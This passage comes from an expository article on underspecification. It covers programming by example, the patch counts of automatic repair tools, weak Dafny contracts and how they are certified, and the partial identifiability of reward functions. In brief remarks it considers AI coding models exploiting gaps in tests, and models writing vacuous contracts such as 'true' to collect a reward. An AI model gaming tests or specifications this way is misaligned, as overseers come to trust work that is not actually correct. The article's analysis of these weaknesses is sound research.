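Gulwani objected to distinguishing inputs for a different reason. A spreadsheet user usually wants one column filled in, so it doesn't matter if the remaining programs differ on inputs that aren't in the column. On an Excel help forum, someone wanted to extract phone numbers from messy rows. After two attempts that failed on some rows, an expert satisfied the user with a program that extracted the first text of the form XXX-XXX-XXXX, where X is any character. A program that required digits, or one that required the area code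 865, would behave differently on some inputs but might have filled in the column the same way.

Gulwani's tool runs every program consistent with the examples on every row and highlights the rows where the programs disagree. This saves the user a lot of work, but the result is safe only for that spreadsheet. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to add up visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder and gave a few examples. The tool filled the column correctly with a program that checked whether the address had six slashes instead of looking for the word "pictures". This worked because all the picture pages in the data had six slashes and no other pages did, but the program could be wrong on next month's data.

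The time it takes to answer each question also matters. In Peleg and colleagues' histogram task, people who could answer only with examples took a median of 132 seconds per round, while people who could only mark parts of the code to keep or remove took 60 seconds. The second group needed more rounds (a median of 8 instead of 2), and total times didn't differ significantly.

### Who picks the examples

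The number of examples needed depends heavily on how they are chosen. Suppose they arrive at random, and someone wants to be fairly sure that any program that fits them is nearly always right. Let H be the set of behaviors the language can express, and |H| its size. Call a behavior bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad behavior survives one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad behavior survives is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

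m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If every program in the median task behaved differently, H would have 71,211 members, and 284 examples would be enough with ε and δ both at 5%. If H had 10^100 members, 4,666 would be enough. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of behaviors, which is why learning from examples is possible in a large language.

The bound is often loose. It requires 171 random cases for the alarm with three sensors, which has 256 possible behaviors. But the alarm has only eight different cases, and if they are equally likely, about 38 random draws will include all of them with 95% probability.

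It also requires that the target be in H, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that they come from the same source as the inputs the program will later receive. In *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019) mention a system that was correct on 97% of artificial spreadsheet tasks like those it trained on but 38% of real ones. They also point out that many random examples are redundant. They used a constraint solver to find inputs that made each line of a program behave in different ways, and the resulting examples distinguished between programs better than random ones did.

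Someone who already knows the target can identify it with even fewer examples. Suppose the target in Xiong's example is "x > 637". A teacher can rule out every other candidate with two examples, "false for 637" and "true for 638". A learner who doesn't know the target needs ten questions to find the same boundary. With n candidates, the teacher still needs two examples, while the learner needs about log2 n questions.

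Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns made this idea precise with the *teaching dimension*. Each possible target has a smallest set of examples that rules out every other behavior in H, and the teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. It is 2 for the thresholds. It is 8 for the alarm because knowing what it does in any seven cases doesn't determine what it does in the eighth, so even a perfect teacher must give all eight.

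The number of possible behaviors doesn't determine the teaching dimension. Suppose a lock has 1,000 possible codes and opens either for exactly one of them or for none. That gives 1,001 possible behaviors, almost the same number as in the threshold example. If the lock opens only for 4-1-7, one example is enough to teach that. But if it opens for no code, a teacher has to demonstrate all 1,000 failures, because any code left out might be the one that works. Random examples don't help much here. With ε at 5%, 199 of them satisfy the bound, but concluding that one code works when none does is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, which is within the error the bound allows.

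A tool can also infer what a person meant from their choice of examples. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) studied this for text patterns in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*. For example, a user might give "ab" as a string that fits the pattern. Two candidates are some a's followed by some b's, and the same pattern with an optional c at the end. Both accept "ab", so a literal reading gives each probability 1/2. But a user with the second pattern in mind would probably have included a c, so the first pattern is more likely.

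Suppose the only possible examples are "ab" and "abc", and that the first pattern matches only "ab" while the second matches both. Someone who means the second pattern could give either example. A literal listener would then guess the right pattern with probability 1/2 after hearing "ab" and with probability 1 after hearing "abc". If people choose examples in proportion to these probabilities, someone who means the second pattern gives "ab" 1/3 of the time, while someone who means the first always does. On hearing "ab", the tool should therefore favor the first pattern by 1 to 1/3, which gives it probability 3/4.

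Vaduguru and colleagues used this reasoning to select training examples for a neural network. In tests with 11 people, the network was 22.8 percentage points more accurate than one trained on random examples, a relative increase of 51%. The benefit depends on users choosing their examples helpfully, so a test suite assembled for another purpose doesn't support the same inference.

### Preferring some programs to others

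FlashFill usually needs far fewer examples than any of these calculations suggest. On more than 175 tasks from Excel's developers and help forums, Singh and Gulwani's version needed 1.48 examples on average, and one example was enough for 74% of tasks. One example leaves millions of programs, so FlashFill relies mostly on ranking to choose among them. It scores the programs in the version space and uses the top-ranked one.

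Ranking is easier than elimination because wrong programs can stay in the version space as long as one correct program ranks above all of them. An earlier version of FlashFill used a hand-written ranking that placed simpler programs higher, and needed 4.17 examples on average. Singh and Gulwani replaced this ranking with one learned from other tasks.

Their examples show why simplicity wasn't enough. In "Mr. Roger", the "r" in "Mr." should be fixed text, but when a user turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", the "M" should come from the input. A rule that treats single letters as fixed text would solve the first task and fail the second. The learned ranking also uses other clues. The "r" sits between two fixed characters, and the "M" is a capital that appears unchanged in the name.

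If the preference is wrong, the tool fills in the wrong answer. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* describes a user who turned "Rebecca" into "Dr. Rebecca" and got "Do. Oliver" on the next row. The tool preferred programs with little fixed text, and programs that take the first letter of the input were common, so it took the "r" in "Dr." from "Rebecca". A ranking learned from the structure of programs, instead of written by hand, made the same mistake. The researchers fixed it by looking at what a program does as it runs. The faulty program uses the first letter of "Rebecca" twice, once for the title and once for the name, and people seldom want a program that extracts overlapping pieces.

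The researchers also used the programs' outputs to choose among them. Suppose a user's example adds the missing closing bracket to "[CPT-00350", and another row, "[CPT-115]", already has one. The simplest program adds a bracket to every row and produces "[CPT-115]]". If the system prefers columns whose entries look alike, it picks a longer program that gets both rows right. This preference uses information from the rest of the spreadsheet that the examples don't contain. It would lead to the wrong program for a user who wanted one entry to look different.

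A change to the bound shows how much a preference can save. Before seeing any examples, give each behavior in H a probability p, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. If we divide the permitted risk δ among the behaviors in proportion to p, the same argument shows that a behavior that fits

m ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs, and this holds for all behaviors at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If all 10^100 behaviors have equal probability, this is the old bound, and 4,666 examples are needed. A behavior with a probability of 1/10 needs only 106.

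This guarantee holds even if the preference is badly chosen. Random examples soon rule out a favored program that is wrong on most inputs, and "Do. Oliver" would have disappeared as soon as the user corrected that row. A bad preference mainly affects users who want a program that the tool rates as unlikely. If the target has one millionth of the probability in the version space, finding it takes about 20 yes/no answers, even when each question divides the probability evenly. With no preference, 11 might have been enough for the median of 1,663 programs. A favored program that is wrong only on rare inputs can also remain for a long time, because random examples seldom include those inputs.

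### Patches that pass the tests

Spreadsheet users can correct a bad row, but there is often no one to correct an automatic software repair tool. The tool takes a faulty program and a test suite, tries changes to the code, and keeps a change (a *patch*) if the program then passes every test. The most direct count of the patches that pass is still in Long and Rinard (2016), *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They studied 69 real defects in eight open-source programs and searched for patches to each defect in 16 ways, for a total of 1,104 search spaces. The searches varied in how many lines of code the tool could change and which kinds of change it could make.

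For 45 of the defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch, and no defect had more than four in any space. In seven of the eight programs, passing patches typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to a thousand times. In the eighth, the php interpreter, they outnumbered correct ones by only tens of times. Long and Rinard attributed this to php's larger test suite, which had 8,471 tests, while no other program had more than 773. For three of the php defects, only correct patches passed the tests.

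The repair tools SPR and Prophet search the same spaces in different orders. SPR orders candidate patches by hand-written rules, and Prophet uses a ranking learned from patches human developers wrote. In the standard search space, 19 defects had a correct patch. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of them with SPR and 15 with Prophet. The table shows Prophet's results after up to 12 hours of searching per defect.

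| Programs and search space | Passing patches found | Correct patches found | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Defects where a correct patch passed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven programs, standard | 2,564 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Seven programs, largest | 7,919 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| php, standard | 285 | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| php, largest | 183 | 6 | 13 | 4 |

In the first row, a patch picked at random from the passing ones would be correct about 0.3% of the time, but Prophet's first passing patch was correct for five of the six defects that could be fixed. Its ranking supplied most of the information that the tests lacked. A ranking can't help if the search space contains no correct patch, which was the case for three more defects in those seven programs where Prophet offered a wrong patch.

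A richer search space made the results worse. The largest space contained correct patches for 11 defects in the seven programs instead of 6, but the first passing patch Prophet found was correct for only 2. Prophet had more candidates to test in the same 12 hours, and more wrong patches could pass the tests before a correct one did. A more expressive language helps only if the tests or the ranking also improve.

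Long and Rinard counted patches rather than behaviors, so some of the wrong patches may have behaved the same as one another. They judged correctness by hand, which they found easy because the correct patches were small and matched the developers' own. Correctness is much harder to judge for a larger change, because it can be correct in many forms.

That difficulty appears in measurements of current AI coding tools. Wang and colleagues inspected passing patches that behaved differently from the developers' own, but had to leave most of them undecided. If these patches are typical, between 8% and 28% of all passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong in a way the comparison could detect, depending on how many of the undecided ones were wrong. METR's figure is higher, at about half, but it covers rejections for any reason.

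These shares are far lower than the 99.7% of passing patches that were wrong in the first row of the table, but the newer tests don't necessarily pin down more. Long and Rinard counted every passing patch their tools could find, while the later studies looked only at patches that AI models wrote. Models have learned from a great deal of human code, so they tend strongly to write the kinds of changes that developers make. The share of their passing patches that are wrong therefore depends on both the tests and this tendency. That share could rise with the same tests if training gave a model a different tendency, such as exploiting gaps in the tests.

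## How can a formal specification be shown to be too weak?

A formal *contract* covers every valid input, whereas a test suite checks only the inputs someone included. The contract's *precondition* defines which inputs a program must handle, and its *postcondition* defines what must be true of the output. A tool called a verifier tries to prove that the program finishes on every input that meets the precondition and that its output meets the postcondition.

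Much of the recent work on weak contracts uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the contract next to the code and adds hints, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. Dafny turns the code, contract and hints into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver.

A successful proof shows that a program satisfies its contract, but not which other programs would satisfy it too. The postcondition "true" holds for any output, so every program that finishes satisfies it. Verification can therefore succeed even when the contract is far too weak. This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to become good at writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects every invalid attempt and the AI can try again. Kleppmann thought the difficulty would then move to stating the right contract.

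### The largest number in a list

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list. Suppose its precondition is that the list isn't empty, and its postcondition is that the result is no smaller than any element. A correct program passes verification, but for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the contract accepts 5 and every larger number, such as 100.

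Adding "the result is an element of the list" fixes the output. To see why, suppose two results both meet the new contract. Each is in the list, so each must be at least as large as the other, and they are therefore equal. Neither clause is enough alone, as a count shows if results can be whole numbers from 0 to 100:

| Postcondition | Results allowed for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | Open bits |
|---|---|---|
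| True | 101 | 6.7 |
| No smaller than any element | 96 | 6.6 |
| An element of the list | 4 | 2 |
| Both clauses | 1 | 0 |

A weak contract also makes it harder to verify programs that call this function, because Dafny checks them using only the function's contract, not its code. Suppose a program calls the function to find the largest number in a list, then looks up that number's position. With the weak contract, Dafny can't prove that the number is in the list, even though the code always returns an element.

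Huang and colleagues' code returns −1 for an empty list, but the contract's precondition excludes empty lists, so the contract also permits any result for them. This does no harm if every caller checks for empty lists first.

### Certificates of strength and weakness

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, November 2026) turned this kind of argument into an automatic test. A strong contract allows exactly one output for every valid input, which leaves 0 open bits, and a weak one leaves more. The paper also calls a contract vacuous if no input meets its precondition, and infeasible if some valid input has no allowed output. The tool tries to produce a certificate of strength or weakness that anyone can recheck with Dafny.

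To prove strength, DafnyCert writes a short extra program that calls the method twice on the same input, with the postcondition that the two outputs are equal. Dafny can use only the method's contract when it reasons about each call. If Q(x, y) means that output y meets the postcondition on input x, Dafny has to prove that

for every valid x, if Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂.

This applies the argument about the largest number to any contract. A successful proof means that the contract allows at most one output per input. It allows at least one because Dafny has already verified that the method satisfies the contract.

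A contradictory precondition could make the proof meaningless, because anything follows from a contradiction. DafnyCert therefore adds the claim "false" at the end of the extra program and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. Dafny might not detect a contradiction, so a certificate of strength still depends on the assumption that some input meets the precondition.

A failed proof doesn't show that the contract is weak. One method in the study adds each pair of neighboring numbers in a list. Its contract fixes the length of the answer and every element, but Dafny didn't automatically prove that two lists with the same length and the same elements are equal. With a hint, the proof succeeded.

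Showing that a contract is too weak requires two programs that Dafny verifies against it and a valid input on which their outputs differ. The contract therefore allows at least two outputs for that input.

One method in the study computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its contract requires only that the answer not be negative, though the benchmark that supplied the contract had labeled it strong. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with the line "result := 0", and Dafny verified it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

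DafnyCert finds such replacements by changing the original program in many ways, keeping the versions that Dafny verifies, and running them on a sample of up to 200 valid inputs. Valid inputs can be hard to find by chance. For example, the ladder's rungs must be in increasing order, and random lists rarely are. So the tool reads common kinds of precondition and builds inputs that satisfy them, which raised the share of methods with at least one valid input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

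The crudest change, which replaces the whole method with default outputs such as zero or an empty list, exposed the most weak contracts. In a sample of 491 methods, 431 had weak contracts, and 68.7% of those contracts accepted a method that only returned default outputs.

### How often the labels were wrong

Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and DafnyCert certified 91.3% of them automatically. For the other 340, the researchers wrote four certificates by hand and had an AI agent write the rest for about $90. They didn't need to trust the agent, because a separate checker checks that each certificate leaves the contract unchanged and doesn't assume what it is meant to prove, and Dafny then rechecks the proofs. Of the 3,910 contracts, 3,323 were weak and 587 were strong.

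Both benchmarks came with contracts already labeled strong or weak. In VeriEquivBench, each label covers a whole file, so the fairest comparison uses only files with a single method.

| Benchmark | Contracts | Certified weak | Labeled strong | Labeled strong but certified weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 51 | 185 | 19 (10.3%) |
| VeriEquivBench, single-method files | 1,534 | 1,339 | 359 | 252 (70.2%) |

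People labeled the contracts in Dafny-Synthesis by judging whether each one captured its task. VeriEquivBench labels contracts by how a language model produced them. The model first translated a task description into a contract, which the benchmark labeled strong. It then wrote a program that Dafny could verify, and the benchmark labeled that program's contract weak. Silva and colleagues examined ten contracts that were labeled weak but certified strong, and all ten matched their task descriptions. For five of these tasks, the contract labeled strong had no postcondition.

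The share of weak contracts is 23% in one benchmark and 87% in the other. Language models wrote the programs in both, and the tasks are small exercises, so these shares don't apply to industrial software.

A certificate of weakness doesn't measure how weak a contract is. The ladder contract allows every non-negative number for every ladder, but it gets the same label as a contract that leaves one choice open on one unusual input. A person can look at the witness input and decide how much the difference matters.

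### Scoring a contract with mutants

Before DafnyCert, the usual way to test a contract was to count *mutants*, copies of the program with one small deliberate change. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail verification. In the program for the largest number, for example, we could make three changes:

- Return the result plus one. The weak contract accepts this and the full contract rejects it.
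- Reverse the comparison, so that the program returns the smallest number. Both contracts reject this.
- Replace the comparison "at least as large as" with "larger than". The program still returns the same number for every list, so both contracts accept it.

The weak contract rejects one of the three mutants and the full contract rejects two. The full contract can't score 100% because the last mutant is *equivalent* to the original, meaning it has the same behavior, so the contract should accept it.

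Equivalent mutants are common in practice. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, and the average score per program was 82%. More than 11,000 of the surviving mutants were in methods with postconditions. One person examined 284 of these by hand in eight hours and found that 77 showed a real weakness in the specification, 157 were equivalent to the original program and 50 were unclear. At that pace, examining the rest of the 11,000 would take about 300 hours.

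The 77 informative mutants came from only five weak contracts. One, for adding a value to a search tree, required the result to be a properly ordered tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a method that left the tree unchanged would pass. Another was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists but didn't require the result to include every shared element, so the empty list always satisfied it. Lahiri describes the same fault in a contract that expert reviewers had rated strong.

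A mutation score can also be too high. A mutant counts as rejected whenever Dafny fails to verify it, even if the specification allows all its outputs and verification fails only because the hints were written for the original program. The mutations may also include none that exposes the weakness. Silva and colleagues used the score as a fallback for the hardest methods in their set, the 324 that their tool couldn't certify automatically. Of the 72 with strong contracts, 61 scored below 100% because of equivalent mutants. Of the 252 with weak contracts, 21 scored 100%.

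Another shortcut is to check whether the proof uses every line of the program, on the theory that an unused line does something the contract doesn't mention. Silva and colleagues compared their certificates with ProofPulse, which works this way, and found that 393 of the 805 contracts ProofPulse rated strong were weak. In the largest-number example, proving that the result is no smaller than any element uses every step of the search, yet the contract still accepts the wrong answer 100.

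### Changing the outputs instead

Huang and colleagues avoid equivalent mutants by leaving the program alone and changing its outputs. They run the program on an input, replace the output with a different one, and check whether the contract rejects the new pair. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, each changed pair is something it could never produce. For the largest number, they used four pairs:

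| Input | Program's output | Changed output | Weak contract | Contract with "is an element" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak contract scores 0.25. The other contract scores 0.75, because it too leaves the result for an empty list open.

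Huang and colleagues used this rejection rate to train language models to write contracts. A contract earned the reward only if the program also passed verification against it. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, a model could do well by writing contracts that are easy to prove, such as "true". On a benchmark unlike the training data, a model with 7 billion parameters had a rate of successful verification 50% higher, in relative terms, than one trained only to imitate examples, and its score for rejecting wrong outputs was 26% higher.

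The score depends on the choice of wrong outputs. If they were all smaller than the largest element, the weak contract would reject them all and score 1. To make this less likely, Huang and colleagues had a language model look for wrong outputs that a weak contract might accept, then use the results to suggest more.

"Wrong" here also means only "different from what the program does". If the program has a bug, the changed output could be the correct one, and the reward then favors a contract that requires the program's incorrect output. Lahiri's version of the measure uses the expected outputs in a test suite, so it can assess a contract before anyone has written the program, but those outputs must be correct.

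*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) contains 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects, with an average of about 24 mutants per method. Some mutants came from fixed rules, such as reversing a condition, and a language model wrote the others. A set of postconditions counted as complete if the original program satisfied it on all the tests and every mutant violated it on at least one.

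Each kind of mutant caught weaknesses that the other missed. About a fifth of the postcondition sets that rejected every rule-based mutant accepted at least one of the language model's mutants. The share ranged from 16% to 31%, depending on the programming language and on whether the model writing the postconditions had seen the code, the comments or both. Testing with only the language model's mutants wrongly passed 7% to 21% of sets. These figures are averages over the five language models that wrote postconditions, and some of those models produced few complete sets.

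Adding mutants can lower but never raise the number of contracts that count as complete. Of the contract sets written by OpenAI's GPT-5, 33% counted as complete with a random tenth of the mutants and 26% with all of them. The percentage had nearly stopped falling once 80% of the mutants were in use, but this shows only that more mutants of the same kinds would make little difference.

In the same study, models were much better at writing true postconditions than complete ones. Of the sets of postconditions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) wrote, 63% held on all the tests, but only 21% were complete. Of 50 sampled mutants that went undetected, 39 did so because the postconditions barely constrained the returned value. For a function that computes the distance between two points, one set required the answer to be non-negative, and zero only when the points are the same. A mutant that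 added 1 before taking the square root met both conditions. For points 3 apart in one direction and 4 in the other, it would return √26, about 5.1, instead of 5.

### Verified systems that accepted bugs

Researchers have also found weak contracts in large systems whose developers put great effort into verification. Amaral and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Pedro Fonseca and others found 16 faults in three verified distributed systems, some of them in the contracts.

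One of the three was IronFleet, which Microsoft researchers wrote in Dafny. It includes a service in which several computers keep copies of the same data and carry out clients' requests. A client that gets no reply may resend its request, and the service has to recognize the duplicate. Otherwise, it could transfer money twice. IronFleet's code recognized duplicates, but as Silva and colleagues recount, its contract didn't require this. Fonseca's team turned the check off with a small patch, and the system still passed verification. The patched system is the kind of evidence DafnyCert looks for, a second program that passes verification but behaves differently.

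A later project, IronSpec, found ten faults in the contracts of six verified Dafny systems. Each fault allowed an incorrect program to pass verification. One of IronSpec's techniques makes a contract stricter without changing the program. If the program still passes, the original contract required less than the program does. For example, if the contract is for finding the largest number, IronSpec might add that the result must be an element of the input, and the program would still pass. Amaral and colleagues report that this technique found two faults in 14 methods. A person has to judge whether each added requirement is necessary, because a program may do more than anyone needs.

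Some faults lie in the description of the program's environment. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. The proof relies on a model of the processor, and the model for PowerPC chips set no limit on the size of a number stored inside an instruction. The proof therefore covered instructions containing numbers too large for the real chip's instruction format.

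### When one output per input is too strict

The definition of strength counts a specification as weak if it allows more than one result for the same input, even when nobody cares about the difference. For example, the usual repair for the common-elements contract requires the result to contain exactly the elements that are in both lists, with no duplicates. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, this rules out the empty list but accepts both "2, 3" and "3, 2". The repaired contract is therefore still weak, although a user who wants the common elements probably doesn't mind what order they are in.

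Relaxing the test is a better fix than requiring a particular order. DafnyCert's extra program has to prove that two outputs are equal, but it could instead have to prove that they contain the same elements. The proof would then show that the contract settles everything except the order. Someone still has to decide which differences don't matter, as in Attie and colleagues' method of grouping equivalent outputs.

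Programs that make random choices don't fit the definition. DafnyCert assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input. Without this assumption, one program could produce two different outputs for the same input, so the outputs wouldn't show that there are two different programs. For example, a password generator's contract might require 12 random characters. The contract has to permit a huge number of outputs, since permitting only one would force the generator to produce the same password every time. The intended behavior depends on how likely each password is, and a condition on single outputs can't express that.

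A strong contract can also require the wrong output. "The result is an element and is no larger than any other" allows exactly one answer for each list, but that answer is the smallest number, which is wrong if the task asks for the largest. Silva and colleagues found a real case in Dafny-Synthesis, where human reviewers had labeled a contract weak and the tool certified it strong. Both were partly right, because the contract determined one behavior, but that behavior didn't match the task. Finding this kind of misspecification takes the task description, the person who wanted the program, or perhaps a second contract written independently from the same description.

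A certificate of weakness at least gives that person an easy question to answer, such as whether the ladder should have 0 rungs. Lahiri reports a small study of TiCoder, the system that asks users about inputs on which candidate programs disagree. The 15 professional developers in the study correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

### Contracts that are partial on purpose

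Lahiri argues that people should choose how much to specify according to how reliable the software has to be. A few tests can settle the most likely misunderstandings. A full contract supports a proof for every input. The most detailed option is a description in a specialized language from which a tool can generate the program, and 3DGen has produced verified code for reading 20 network formats this way. Even incomplete contracts can catch mistakes. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs in large Java projects.

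The largest recent example of a deliberately partial specification comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that all the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or feeding it many generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

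OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI") explains that the project turned these fuzz tests into formal specifications. A fuzz test tries some inputs, while the proof covers all of them up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a proof that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no one could test them all. The result applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and, like CompCert's proof, depends on the model being accurate.

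This specification is an extremely weak description of what the libraries should do. An image library that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it, unless a test's assertions also checked the output. But the specification does rule out memory errors, which attackers often exploit to take over a computer. According to OpenNET, while working on the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

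The same project proved a more demanding property, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for zlib's data format. Even this standard lets a compressor encode the same file in many ways, as long as decompression restores it. A contract that allowed only one encoding would be strong by Silva and colleagues' definition, but it would also rule out any compressor that makes smaller files.

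## How much of a reward function do demonstrations and preferences reveal?

Nobody can state exactly what counts as driving well or giving helpful advice, the way a data-format standard can define an acceptable compressed file. But people can demonstrate these tasks or say which of two attempts they prefer. *Reward learning* uses this feedback to infer a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A training process can then search for the behavior with the highest total reward. Reward learning from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

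Copying the demonstrations covers only the circumstances the expert faced, though it is simpler than inferring a reward function. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial trades. Records from before the tax show how investors traded without it, but to predict how they would react to it, economists need to know what the investors want.

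Feedback is a partial specification of the reward function. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the *feasible set* as all the reward functions that fit the feedback. Each piece of feedback has its own feasible set, and the functions that fit all the feedback are in the overlap of these sets. If the overlap contains several functions, training may use the wrong one.

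*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derives the feasible set of reward functions for an expert who always behaves optimally. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every situation, taking a different action once and then returning to the expert's behavior would not increase the total reward. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so a computer can describe the whole set without listing its members.

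The set always includes the functions that give every action the same reward. Every behavior is optimal under such a function, so any demonstration fits it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that more demonstrations therefore don't rule these functions out.

### Three actions

Suppose an expert repeatedly faces the same choice among three actions, whose unknown rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ lie between 0 and 1. The possible reward functions fill a cube with sides of length 1. If the expert always chooses optimally and always picks action 1, then r₁ is at least as large as the other two. Each action has the largest reward in an equal share of the cube, so one third remains. If we also learn that action 2 is better than action 3, only one of the six orders remains, which is one sixth of the cube.

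That sixth still contains very different reward functions. For example, action 2 is nearly as good as action 1 if the rewards are 1, 0.99 and 0, but nearly as bad as action 3 if they are 1, 0.01 and 0.

Now suppose the expert picks action 1 70% of the time, action 2 20% of the time and action 3 10% of the time. Many methods assume that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(reward), so they usually pick good actions but sometimes make mistakes. The ratio of two probabilities then gives the difference between two rewards:

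r₁ − r₂ = ln(0.7 / 0.2) = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25

r₂ − r₃ = ln(0.2 / 0.1) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The rewards are determined except for a constant that could be added to all three. The two differences add up to 1.95, so no reward function can fit the formula and keep all three rewards between 0 and 1. We therefore have to drop that range.

Most of this precision comes from the assumption about the expert. Suppose the expert always means to choose action 1 but presses the wrong button 30% of the time, hitting button 2 more often than button 3 because it is closer. The percentages could be the same, but we could infer from them only that action 1 is best, and action 3 might be better than action 2.

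A weaker assumption is that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is unknown. An expert with a large β almost always picks the best action, and one with a β near zero chooses almost at random. Under this assumption, the percentages fix only β(r₁ − r₂) and β(r₂ − r₃). The reward differences could be 1.25 and 0.69 with β = 1, or 12.5 and 6.9 with β = 0.1, so the percentages can't show whether the expert is choosing carefully between similar rewards or carelessly between very different ones.

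| Observation | Assumption about the expert | Reward functions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks action 1 | Always optimal | One third of the cube |
| Also says action 2 beats action 3 | Always optimal | One sixth of the cube |
| Picks 70%, 20%, 10% | Means to pick the best action but sometimes presses the wrong button | One third of the cube |
| Picks 70%, 20%, 10% | Probability proportional to exp(reward) | A line (one free number) |
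| Picks 70%, 20%, 10% | Probability proportional to exp(β × reward), β unknown | Half of a plane (two free numbers) |

The last two rows differ in their number of free dimensions but not in volume, because a line and a plane both have zero volume. Dimension likewise separated temporal rules that all had density 0.

### Potential shaping

Most tasks involve a series of choices, and this gives reward functions more ways to differ without changing behavior. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot. It can leave a parcel in a nearby locker for a reward of 5, or it can drive to a bridge for no reward and then to the customer's door for a reward of 10. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.9, so later rewards count for less. The route over the bridge is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the locker's 5, so an optimal robot takes it.

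A second reward function gives 9 for reaching the bridge, 0 for going on to the door and 5 for the locker. The two routes are still worth 9 and 5, so the robot behaves the same way, but on the better route it now gets no reward for delivering the parcel.

This is an example of *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states where the task is over, and change the reward for going from s to the next state s′ to

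R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 10 at the bridge and zero elsewhere. After discounting, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. The total for any route therefore changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route from there. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping preserves optimal behavior in every environment with the same discount factor.

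Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what else could remain open for an expert who maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied behavior. Such an expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, divided by a known number λ that sets the size of the bonus. If the expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the reward functions that fit are exactly those of the form

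R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the possible next states),

where v can be any function of the state. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over what might happen next. One number per state is therefore free. With 100 states and four actions, the reward function has 400 numbers. The expert's behavior supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 300 in all, and 100 numbers remain open. With a single state, the one free number is the constant from the three-action example.

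### Comparing sources of feedback

Different kinds of feedback leave different things open. To compare them, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of feedback as a function f that turns a reward function into data. For demonstrations, f(R) is the behavior of an expert whose reward function is R. Even unlimited data can't separate R from another function R′ if f(R′) = f(R), and the source's ambiguity is the set of all such functions. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if, for every pair of reward functions,

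f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

This holds whenever one could compute g's data from f's. In the three-action example, the three sources form a chain. If we know the formula behind the expert's exact percentages, we can compute the ranking of the actions from them, and the ranking determines the best action.

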